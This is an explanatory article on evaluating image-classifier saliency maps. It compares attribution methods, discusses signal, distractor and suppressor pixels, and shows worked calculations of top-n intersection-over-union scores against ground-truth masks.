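# Scoring saliency maps against known signal and distractor regions with intersection over union

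## What is a saliency map, and what would make one correct?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". The image is an array of numbers, with one number for each pixel, or three if the image is in colour. Today the program is almost always a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations with weights tuned on labelled examples. Nobody writes the network a rule for recognising a greyhound, and the rule it learns is hard to work out from its weights.

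A saliency map is an attempt to recover a little of that rule for one image. It is an array that scores each pixel's importance to the model's output, and people usually view it as a heatmap over the image. An attribution method is a procedure that produces a saliency map from a model and an image.

An early use of saliency maps shows their appeal. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy at test time, and the saliency maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, a retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test. Saliency maps have since become routine,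 although Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, still find no consensus on what they are for.

### How the main methods assign importance

One of the first saliency methods for neural networks uses the gradient. If the score for a class were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of a pixel's weight would give its importance. A deep network's class score is a more complicated function, but *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points out that a weighted sum approximates it near any given image. The weights in that sum are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and the saliency map is their absolute value.

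Gradients can miss inputs that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image x′ (typically all black) to the actual image x:

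IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the baseline, a property called completeness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output score and passes it back through the network. At each layer, a neuron divides its share among its inputs, typically in proportion to what each contributed, so that the total stays the same down to the pixels. More than one division can conserve the total, though. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) show two rules that do so for the same simple classifier in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and one of them gives every input relevance of the same sign as the prediction.

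LIME and SHAP don't need access to the network's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records how the prediction changes. LIME then fits a linear model to the results, and each patch's coefficient is its score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the change in the expected prediction when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Calculating this exactly takes too much computation for most images, so people approximate it.

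Grad-CAM, the method behind the doctor and nurse maps, stops the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. This layer produces many small "feature maps", each showing where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. For the networks of 2016, the result was a 14 by 14 grid that had to be stretched to the size of the image, so Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

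These methods can disagree even about a simple function. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while averaging over orders, as SHAP does, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that each derivation of Integrated Gradients from axioms fixes the type of method and the path in advance. So there may be no fact about exactly how much credit an input deserves. It is much easier to decide whether an input deserves any credit. If the function had a third input and ignored it, both methods would give that input zero.

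### Why looking at the map does not settle the matter

In *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, a network correctly classifies a photograph of ramen as "soup bowl", with a probability of 50%. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, highlights eggs, meat and the area around the chopsticks. Grad-CAM highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network may recognise soup bowls by eggs and chopsticks, or by the rim of the bowl and some of the contents. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't determine which is true by looking at the two maps.

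Worse, a map can look right and have nothing to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back, did not change, and they still picked out the object after the network had lost everything it had learned. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. Integrated Gradients maps for handwritten digits still showed the digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for legitimate explanations.

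Failing such a test is strong evidence against a saliency map, but a map can pass and still be incorrect, since it can change with the weights and be wrong both before and after the change.

A neat saliency map is not necessarily a correct one either. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps, which cover the whole hand and some of the area around it, with maps from a variant called Grad-CAM++, which closely follow the fingers. The Grad-CAM++ maps did worse, although a reader choosing by eye would probably have picked them. When only the region these maps highlighted remained visible, the network's confidence fell by 97.40% on average, apparently because the network also used what lay around the fingers. Some of that drop may come from the masking itself, since a few fingers on an otherwise blank image resemble nothing in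 the training data.

### Expected and ground-truth attribution

Under the definition in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which is close to common usage, an explanation should identify all the image regions that substantially influence the model's output, and no others. Whether a map is correct therefore depends only on the model, not on the object in the label or on what a sensible person would look at.

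Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, illustrate the difference with a network trained to detect baseball bats in photographs. A person expects the pixels of the bat to matter, and Kim and colleagues call a map that highlights them the expected attribution. But bats tend to appear with hitters and gloves, and a network might detect the bat from the hitter and glove together without using the bat at all. The ground-truth attribution, which is the set of pixels a correct map should highlight, would then cover the hitter and glove but not the bat. High accuracy does not rule this out, because a network that ignores the bat can be right about as often as one that uses it if the test photographs contain the same combinations of objects.

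Suppose someone draws a box around the bat and scores maps by how well they match it. Four things can happen:

| The network relies on | The map highlights | Match with the box | Is the map correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bat | the bat | good | yes |
| the bat | the hitter and glove | poor | no |
| the hitter and glove | the bat | good | no |
| the hitter and glove | the hitter and glove | poor | yes |

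The score reflects the map's correctness only if the network relies on the bat, and the map was supposed to show whether it does. Kim and colleagues also consider a network that relies on the glove when the hitter is present and on the bat otherwise. For such a network, the correct map depends on the photograph.

The last row of the table resembles a well-known experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. For a husky mistaken for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. Scoring that map against a box around the dog would have marked it as a failure, but the maps helped people find the classifier's flaw. Of 27 graduate students,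 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the maps and 3 did afterwards, while the number who named snow as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25.

*LIMEtree* (2020) revisits the husky photograph and finds that LIME's explanation depends on the colour used to hide each patch. A patch of snow replaced with its own average colour still looks like snow, so the prediction may barely change. The classifier's behaviour on the 60 other photographs and the way its makers chose the training set are better evidence that the classifier used snow.

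### The pointing game, and what it confounds

For years researchers nonetheless scored maps against objects that people had marked. The best-known procedure is the pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016). It computes a map for a named object in a photograph and finds the map's highest point. The point is a hit if it lies within 15 pixels of a marked instance of the object, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the fraction of hits in each object category, averaged over the categories.

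Zhang and colleagues ran the pointing game on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC, with boxes as the ground truth, and on about 40,000 from COCO, with object outlines as the ground truth. They also reported scores for a baseline that ignores the network and always points at the centre of the image. Because photographers tend to put objects in the middle, this baseline scores 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, slightly more than layer-wise relevance propagation on one of the networks (68.1%). On a harder subset, where the object is small and shares the image with another category, the baseline scores 42.6% and the best method 72.3%.

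Other measures use the whole map instead of a single point. *Score-CAM* (2019) measures what share of a map's total importance falls inside the object's box. It excludes images in which the object fills more than half the frame, because almost any map would score well on them. Another option is to keep only the map's high values and measure how much the resulting region overlaps the box, usually as intersection over union (the area they share divided by the area they cover together).

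Zhang and colleagues wanted maps that locate objects, and a marked object is the right standard for that purpose. The same score is misleading as evidence that an explanation is correct, as two of their own failure cases show. Each photograph contained two objects that usually occur together, a sink and its tap in one and skis and ski poles in the other. When asked to locate one of the pair, the method pointed at its companion. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the network, whose attention "falsely focuses" on the companion object. If they are right, the map correctly showed where the network was attending, but the pointing game still records a miss.

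Kim and colleagues point out that such evaluations confound the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model. A low score may mean that the map misrepresents what the network uses, or that the map is accurate and the network uses something unexpected. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that one can regard the misses as the most insightful cases for this reason. Testing every method on the same network doesn't solve the problem, even though the network's faults are then common to all. If the network relies on context, a method that highlights objects regardless of what the network uses will score higher than one that accurately shows the reliance on context.

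The same overlap score can also reasonably be used to measure how far a model agrees with people. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) use it this way in *Shared Interest* and treat the accuracy of the map as a separate issue. Low overlap then helps find interesting images, such as an electric locomotive that the network labels correctly with the help of the tracks. Current work often reports both localization, the match with annotated structure, and faithfulness to the model, as *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) does with separate measures.

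Faithfulness is harder to measure than localization. Researchers usually delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and check how much the prediction drops. But deletion produces images unlike those in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of these altered images from faults in the model or the attribution method. The tests can also contradict each other. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of diseased leaves, deleting pixels in the order given by the maps hurt the prediction less than deleting them at random, but restoring them in that order helped it more than restoring them at random.

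### Images with a known answer

Kim and colleagues avoid the difficulty by making the images themselves. Each image is a black square, 64 pixels on a side, with up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a 10 by 10 pixel box and a 4 by 4 pixel box. The researchers also choose the labels. For example, the label could be 1 if the larger box is present and 0 if it is absent, regardless of the other objects. A network that learns this task has little to rely on except the larger box. The researchers can check that it has learned the intended rule by generating as many new images as they like, differing in a single object, and seeing which differences change the prediction.

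After that check, we know that a correct map highlights the larger box's pixels when the box is present. The letter is just as white and sharp against the black background, but it does not affect the label. A method that responds to conspicuous shapes, as an edge detector does, will highlight both. Here the box is the signal and the letter is the distractor, and a map's highest-ranked pixels can overlap with either.

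## What makes a pixel signal or distractor?

A network that detects the larger box can ignore the letter. A distractor that lies on top of the signal is harder to ignore, because the same pixels contain some of each. To be accurate, a model may have to measure the distractor elsewhere in the image and subtract it. A pixel with no relation to the label can then have a large effect on the output, and it is not obvious whether a correct saliency map should highlight that pixel.

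### Signal and distractor as layers

A common way to define the two words comes from research on brain recordings. An electrode on the scalp picks up many processes at once, such as the brain activity under study and the heartbeat. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe the readings as a sum of contributions. With one contribution of interest, one nuisance and no further noise, the sum is

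x = a·s + d·r

Here x is the list of readings or pixel values, s is the label, coded as 1 or −1, and r is a random number unrelated to the label. The signal pattern a describes how strongly the label shows up in each pixel, and the distractor pattern d does the same for r. The signal is a·s and the distractor is d·r, and a pixel can contain both. The signal mask is the set of pixels where a is not zero.

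*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017) uses the same model. It defines the signal as the part of the input that contains information about the output to be predicted, and the distractor as the rest. It also distinguishes distractors from noise. A model can only average out noise that is independent in each pixel, but a distractor affects several pixels in fixed proportions, so a model can measure its strength in one pixel and remove it from another.

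### The two-pixel case

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, reduce the problem to two pixels:

x₁ = a₁s + d₁r

x₂ = d₂r

y = s

The first pixel contains the label and the distractor, and the second contains only the distractor. A linear model predicts the label y with a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Substituting the two pixels gives

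w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁a₁s + (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)r

For this to equal s whatever r happens to be, w₁a₁ must be 1 and w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ must be 0. The weights are therefore

w = [1/a₁, −d₁/(a₁d₂)]

Take a₁ = 1, d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1. The weights are [1, −2], and the pixel that has nothing to do with the label gets the larger one. Four example images show why the model needs it:

| Label s | Distractor r | x₁ = s + 2r | x₂ = r | x₁ − 2x₂ |
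|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The top two images have opposite labels but differ only in x₂. Even so, x₂ alone doesn't help predict the label, because each of its values occurs equally often with either label. If r follows a standard normal distribution, the best guess is right about 69% of the time from x₁ alone, half the time from x₂ alone, and every time from both pixels together.

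The ratio of the weights, w₂/w₁, is −d₁/d₂, which does not depend on a₁. If the distractor were ten times as strong in the first pixel as in the second, the second pixel would get ten times the weight, however strong the signal was. Kindermans and colleagues conclude more generally that the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. The weights describe how to extract the signal, which can be very different from where the signal is.

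The effect also occurs when the noise cancels only partly. In a noisier example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the second a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The second channel's weight is positive here because the noise in the two channels tends to move in opposite directions. So neither the size nor the sign of a weight reliably shows how a channel relates to the label.

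To find where the signal is, Haufe and colleagues calculate the covariance between each pixel and the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together across the data set. In the two-pixel case the output wᵀx equals s. If the two labels are equally common, the variance of s is 1, so the covariance is a₁ = 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. The same result follows from the weights and the covariances between the pixels. With r of variance 1, the first pixel has variance 5, the second has variance 1 and their covariance is 2, so

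Cov[x, wᵀx] = [5×1 + 2×(−2), 2×1 + 1×(−2)] = [1, 0]

This is the signal pattern. Haufe and colleagues prove more generally that, for any linear model that extracts a quantity from data, exactly one set of patterns leaves only noise uncorrelated with that quantity. They call the model's weights a filter to distinguish them from the pattern. Someone building a brain-computer interface needs a good filter, but a surgeon deciding which tissue to spare needs the pattern, because relying on the weights could lead to cutting in the wrong place.

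### Suppressor variables

The second pixel is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical association with the label but still improves predictions by letting the model cancel noise in other features. All suppressors in the two-pixel model are distractor pixels, but a distractor does not have to act as a suppressor. In the images of boxes and letters, the letter is a distractor but not a suppressor, because it does not contaminate anything needed for the prediction.

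Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. Suppose a disease affects blood pressure and is equally common at all ages. Baseline blood pressure also changes with age, so a model that knows a patient's age can correct for this change and diagnose the disease more accurately. Age is then a suppressor. They suggest that lighting, weather or an object in front of the one to be classified could be suppressors in photographs.

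### Association and influence

Whether a saliency map should highlight a suppressor depends on what makes a pixel important. Wilming and colleagues distinguish two standards. Under the association standard, an important pixel must be statistically associated with the label, meaning that its value, taken alone, changes the odds of the label. Under the influence standard, a pixel is important if it significantly influences the model's output, which for a linear model means that it has a non-zero weight. They do not define influence exactly for more complex models.

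In the two-pixel case, the association mask is [1, 0] and the influence mask is [1, 1]. For the same image and model, a map that highlights both pixels has an IoU of 0.5 with the association mask and 1 with the influence mask. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* defines a correct map by the influence standard.

The association mask can also include pixels the model ignores, as it would if a third pixel contained a clean copy of the label but the model gave it no weight. Wilming and colleagues treat association as necessary but not sufficient for importance, so a map may highlight only pixels in their mask but can leave out those the model does not need. IoU, however, lowers a map's score for every mask pixel it leaves out.

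### The case for influence

A saliency map is supposed to describe the model, and the model does respond to the suppressor. In the two-pixel case, raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by 2, enough to turn a 1 into a −1. A faulty sensor at that pixel would ruin the classifier's output, and an engineer whose map showed only x₁ would have no warning.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict loan defaults on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features with two versions of SHAP. The interventional version breaks the correlations between features and credits only the features the model uses. The observational version keeps the correlations, so it can also credit an unused feature that is correlated with a used one. Chen and colleagues then set the top features to their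 average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. An applicant who wants a different decision needs to know what this particular model responds to, and Chen and colleagues think most uses of explanations are of this kind.

The interventional version also helps with debugging. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), which calls this version "marginal", points out that it can show whether a model depends on body mass index or on weight, even though the two are closely correlated.

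On this view, a map that highlights x₂ is accurate because the model uses x₂, and a benchmark that counts the highlighting as an error penalises a correct explanation.

### The case for association

But people read saliency maps as statements about the label, and they usually take a brain region highlighted for predicting a disease to be a correlate of the disease, or even a cause. In another of Wilming and colleagues' examples, a disease is equally common in both sexes, but the marker used to diagnose it has a different baseline in each, so a good model uses sex to subtract the baseline. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may conclude that sex is a risk factor. A clinician who knows that a highlighted feature is unrelated to the disease may instead reject a model that works well.

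Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the two-pixel case, the output is exactly s, so it is statistically independent of x₂. Changing r alters both pixels but not the output. The influence of x₂ appears only when one pixel is edited without the other, which breaks the relation between the pixels that holds throughout the data. Similarly, a non-zero weight on sex or race in a hiring model could mean that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's effect from the other features.

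This argument is strong when the data will always look the same, but weaker for the engineer, because a faulty sensor changes the input in ways the data does not contain.

Sometimes people use a model only to learn about the world. A biologist choosing genes for further tests, for example, cares little about which ones a particular model uses. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. The observational version of SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional version, because it also assigned importance to informative genes that the model had not used.

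Haufe and colleagues accept that there can be several notions of a correct explanation, and that a developer may reasonably want a list of every feature the model uses. Influence is the right standard for judging whether a map is faithful to the model, and an association mask will mark some faithful maps as wrong. The association mask tests whether a reader can safely take a highlighted pixel to be informative about the label, which also matters. Whenever the model relies on a suppressor, a score against a signal mask can't separate the map's faithfulness from the informativeness of the pixels it highlights.

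The association standard is applied to each pixel separately, so it can miss pixels that are informative only in combination. Suppose that two pixels are each black or white at random, and the label is 1 if they match and −1 if they do not. The two pixels together determine the label, but neither is associated with it alone, so the association mask is empty. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the information can lie entirely in such dependencies. They also note that an object may appear in a different place in each image, so no fixed set of pixels carries the information. A benchmark whose objects vary in position needs a separate mask for each image, based on how that image was constructed.

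### What common methods do with the suppressor

Most of the methods in use give the suppressor some importance. Here are the scores for the second image in the table above, where the label is −1 and both pixels equal 1:

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | 1 | −2 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, basic rule | 1 | −2 |
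| SHAP, interventional | 1 | −2 |
| SHAP, observational | −0.38 | −0.62 |
| Covariance pattern | 1 | 0 |

For a linear model, the gradient is the weights. Integrated Gradients, the basic rule of relevance propagation and interventional SHAP all multiply each weight by the pixel's value, with zero as the baseline. LIME fits its own linear model to this one, so it should recover weights in roughly the same proportion.

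Observational SHAP gives most of the credit to the unrelated pixel, x₂, even though it is supposed to respect the data. When the first pixel is 1, the label is slightly more likely to be 1, so the expected output is 0.24. Learning x₂ then lowers the output to −1, a change of −1.24. If x₂ comes first, it changes nothing, so its average contribution over the two orders is −0.62. An explanation can therefore be "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense without meeting the association standard.

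*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general case, in which the two features have correlated Gaussian noise and the model is the best possible classifier. Whenever the noise is correlated, the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP can give the suppressor non-zero importance. So can counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. The suppressor gets exactly zero importance from the covariance pattern and from the feature importance ranking measure, which calculates how much the model's expected output varies with the value of one feature. The suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature, so looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't reliably exclude it.

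The formulas also apply to deletion tests. In the two-pixel case, replacing x₂ with its average value cuts the model's accuracy from 100% to about 69%, so a deletion test gives a map a higher score for highlighting the suppressor. That score is correct under the influence standard but not under the association standard, so a deletion test can't be used to choose between them.

Many methods behave alike because they use only the model and the image. In a different data set, the two pixels could be independent and the label could depend on x₁ − 2x₂. The best weights would again be [1, −2], but x₂ would now be strongly associated with the label. Given the same image, these methods must produce the same map in both cases, and under the association standard that map cannot be right for both. Any method that meets the standard must also learn something from the data.

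These results are proofs about an idealised case. They show that a method can highlight a pixel unrelated to the label, but not how often this happens with photographs and deep networks. Wilming, Budding and colleagues expect the extent of the problem to vary considerably between applications.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues tried to carry the covariance pattern over to deep networks. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, y = wᵀx, so they treat each neuron as a small linear model with its own signal and distractor. The signal is the part of the neuron's input that varies with the neuron's own output. If an estimate of the signal is good, no linear formula should be able to predict y from what remains after subtracting it. For a linear neuron, this condition leads back to the covariance pattern:

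a = Cov[x, y] / Var[y]

Most neurons in image classifiers then replace negative sums with zero. The weights need to cancel the distractor only when the sum is positive, so Kindermans and colleagues estimate one pattern from the inputs that make the sum positive and another from the rest.

Both methods run a backward pass like the one that computes the gradient, but replace the weights with different numbers. PatternNet uses the pattern for positive sums and produces an image of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution uses the product of each weight and the matching entry of the pattern, and produces a heatmap of contributions to the output. In the two-pixel case, the products are [1×1, −2×0] = [1, 0], so the suppressor gets a score of zero.

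Kindermans and colleagues estimated the patterns for VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, on half of the training images of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and tested them on 50,000 other images. In the higher layers, the direction of a neuron's weights captured hardly more of its signal than a random direction did, while the estimated patterns captured much more. This suggests that in large networks, too, the weights serve in large part to cancel distractors. In a test that deleted patches of 9 by 9 pixels in ranked order, the network's confidence fell fastest with PatternAttribution's ranking. That result is evidence that the highlighted pixels influence the network's output, but it doesn't show whether they are associated with the label.

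Treating neurons separately also weakens the guarantee. For example, the two-pixel model can be rewritten with an extra layer in which one neuron copies x₁, another copies x₂, and the output neuron subtracts twice the second from the first. This network computes the same function. PatternNet correctly passes everything back to the neuron that copies x₁. But that neuron's pattern is [1, 0.4], because x₂ varies with x₁ through the distractor, so PatternNet gives the suppressor, x₂, 40% as much as the informative pixel, x₁. PatternAttribution still gives x₂ zero, since the neuron that copies x₁ has no weight on x₂.

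Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020) demonstrate a different weakness of PatternAttribution in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*. They combined a distractor with the function that climbs to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part, PatternAttribution assigns zero to the informative input, as the plain gradient does, while Integrated Gradients credits both that input and the distractor. Their hybrid sums PatternAttribution maps along the path from the baseline to the image, and it credits the informative input but not the distractor.

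*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) applies the pattern to a model's behaviour around one image. Its method, PatternLocal, converts the weights of a local linear approximation, such as LIME's, into a pattern. On a benchmark of non-linear tasks, PatternLocal gave less importance to unrelated pixels than the other methods did.

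## How is the top-n overlap computed?

With one mask for the signal and another for the distractor, scoring a saliency map is a matter of ranking its pixels and counting where the highest ones fall. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Combine the colour channels, so that each pixel has a single score.
2. Take the absolute value of each score, or keep only the positive scores.
3. Blur the map (optional).
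4. Enlarge the map if it is coarser than the image, and rank the pixels by score.
5. Keep the n highest-ranked pixels, which form the top-n set.
6. Calculate the IoU of the top-n set with each mask.
7. Average each IoU over the images.

Kim and colleagues use a version of this procedure for their images of letters and boxes. They average the three colour channels, blur the result and set n to the number of pixels in the object that decides the label. They call the signal IoU "primary" and the distractor IoU "secondary". *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) reports only the signal IoU, again with n equal to the size of the signal. It defines the signal as the smallest set of pixels that contains as much information about the label as the whole image, provided that the remaining pixels contain none.

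### Turning the map into a ranking

Most attribution methods give each pixel of a colour image three scores, one per channel. There are many ways to reduce these to one score, and the choice can change how pixels rank. For example, one pixel might have scores of 3, −3 and 0, and another 1, 1 and 1. Averaging gives them 0 and 1, so the second pixel ranks higher. Taking the largest absolute value gives them 3 and 1, so the first ranks higher.

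Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found no consensus on this step and tried ten ways of doing it. Their images are computer-generated scenes of simple solids, each paired with a question such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For such questions, the signal is the object asked about. Taking the largest absolute value gave the best rankings for every method that needed this step. Because they used the benchmark's own masks to pick the best option for each method, their published scores are best cases. Some of the ten options give the same result when the score depends on rank, because squaring positive scores, for example, doesn't change their order.

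How a study treats negative scores can determine whether a suppressor enters the top-n set. In the two-pixel example, Integrated Gradients gave x₁ a score of 1 and the suppressor, x₂, a score of −2. With n = 1, ranking by absolute value selects x₂, while keeping only positive scores selects x₁. But those scores explain an output that is high for label 1, and the image had the label −1. If we explain the evidence for label −1 instead, both signs flip, and keeping only positive scores selects the suppressor. A study that keeps only positive scores therefore also has to state which class it is explaining.

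*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) ranks pixels by absolute value. Boggust and colleagues do the same for gradients, but for LIME they keep the five patches with the largest positive scores. Absolute values are suited to finding what influenced the output in either direction, and positive values to finding what supported a particular class.

Blurring replaces each score with an average over the surrounding pixels, which favours clusters of high scores over isolated ones. Suppose an isolated pixel has a score of 9, and a 3 by 3 block elsewhere has a score of 3 throughout. The isolated pixel ranks first, but after averaging over 3 by 3 windows, its score is 1, while the centre of the block still has a score of 3. A blur can therefore help a speckled gradient map whose speckles are densest on the signal. Blurring also spreads high scores across the edges of a region, which matters most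 when the region is small. The smaller box in the images of Kim and colleagues has 16 pixels, and 20 more touch it from outside.

### Coarse maps and ties

Suppose a coarse map, such as one from Grad-CAM, has 4 by 4 cells for a 64 by 64 pixel image, so each cell covers 256 pixels. The signal is a 10 by 10 pixel box inside one cell, and the map gives that cell the highest score. If every pixel gets its cell's score, 256 pixels tie for the top 100 places. Choosing among them at random gives about 39 hits and a signal IoU of 0.24, even though no map with cells this large could do better.

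Arras and colleagues enlarge Grad-CAM maps by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. This removes most of the ties, but it can't add information about where in the cell the object is. The highest scores cluster around the centre of the cell, so the IoU depends on how close the object is to the centre. The masks may also need resizing. CLEVR-XAI scenes are 320 by 480 pixels and the network takes 128 by 128 images, so the masks have to shrink with the images.

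Ties also occur in maps that are not coarse. All the pixels in a LIME patch tie, and methods that set negative values to zero can leave most of the image at exactly zero. The definition in Arras and colleagues puts the pixels in strictly decreasing order, so it does not cover ties. Suppose a map gives positive scores to 40 of the 100 signal pixels and zero to everything else. With n = 100, the other 60 pixels must come from the 4,056 that scored zero. Choosing them at random adds about one hit, for an IoU of 0.26. Software that takes tied pixels in reading order starts at the top of the image, so the same map scores higher if the object is there. A third option is to stop at the 40 pixels with positive scores, which raises the IoU to 40/100 = 0.40.

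When a map is zero everywhere, all its pixels tie in the ranking. Arras and colleagues discard the images for which Grad-CAM produces such a map. Arguably, these images should score zero instead, since a blank map explains nothing, and this would lower Grad-CAM's average.

### The formulas

Let T be the top-n set and S the signal mask. Their IoU is

IoU(T, S) = |T ∩ S| / |T ∪ S|

where the vertical bars stand for the number of pixels. If T has n pixels, S has m pixels and they share h, which are the hits, then adding n and m counts the shared pixels twice. The union therefore has n + m − h pixels, and

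signal IoU = h / (n + m − h)

When n equals the size of the signal, this becomes h/(2n − h). Dividing the top and bottom by n gives a formula in terms of the top-n precision p = h/n, the share of the top-n set that lies on the signal:

signal IoU = p / (2 − p)

| Top-n precision | Signal IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 |
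| 1.00 | 1.00 |

The IoU is lower than the precision, except when both are 0 or both are 1, because each wrong pixel in the top-n set also takes the place of a signal pixel, so the error counts twice.

Since the two sets have the same size, p is also the share of the signal that the map captures, usually called recall. Arras and colleagues call this number "relevance rank accuracy", and Clark and colleagues call it "precision". For a single image, p and the signal IoU can each be computed from the other, and they always rank maps in the same order. Readers comparing papers still need to know which one each paper reports, because a map with a precision of 0.6 has an IoU of 0.43.

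### A worked example

For example, a 64 by 64 image has 4,096 pixels. The signal is a 10 by 10 box and the distractor is a 4 by 4 box, the box sizes in the images of Kim and colleagues. If n is 100, the top 100 pixels might include 60 on the signal, 12 on the distractor and 28 on the background.

| | Signal | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the region | 100 | 16 |
| Pixels shared with the top-n set | 60 | 12 |
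| Pixels in the region, the top-n set or both | 140 | 104 |
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Highest possible IoU | 1 | 0.16 |
| IoU of a random ranking | 0.012 | 0.003 |

The top-n set covers three quarters of the distractor, even though the distractor IoU is only 0.12. The score is low because the top-n set is much larger than the distractor. The union contains at least the 100 pixels of the top-n set, and the overlap contains at most the 16 pixels of the distractor, so the distractor IoU cannot exceed 16/100. In general, the IoU of two sets is at most the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger.

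The same limit applies if the boxes swap roles, so that the signal has 16 pixels and n is 16. A map that places all 16 top pixels on the larger box is completely wrong, yet its distractor IoU is again only 0.16. A distractor IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its maximum, and comparing it directly with the signal IoU is unfair. The share of the distractor that the top-n set covers, or the share of the top-n set that lies on the distractor, is easier to interpret.

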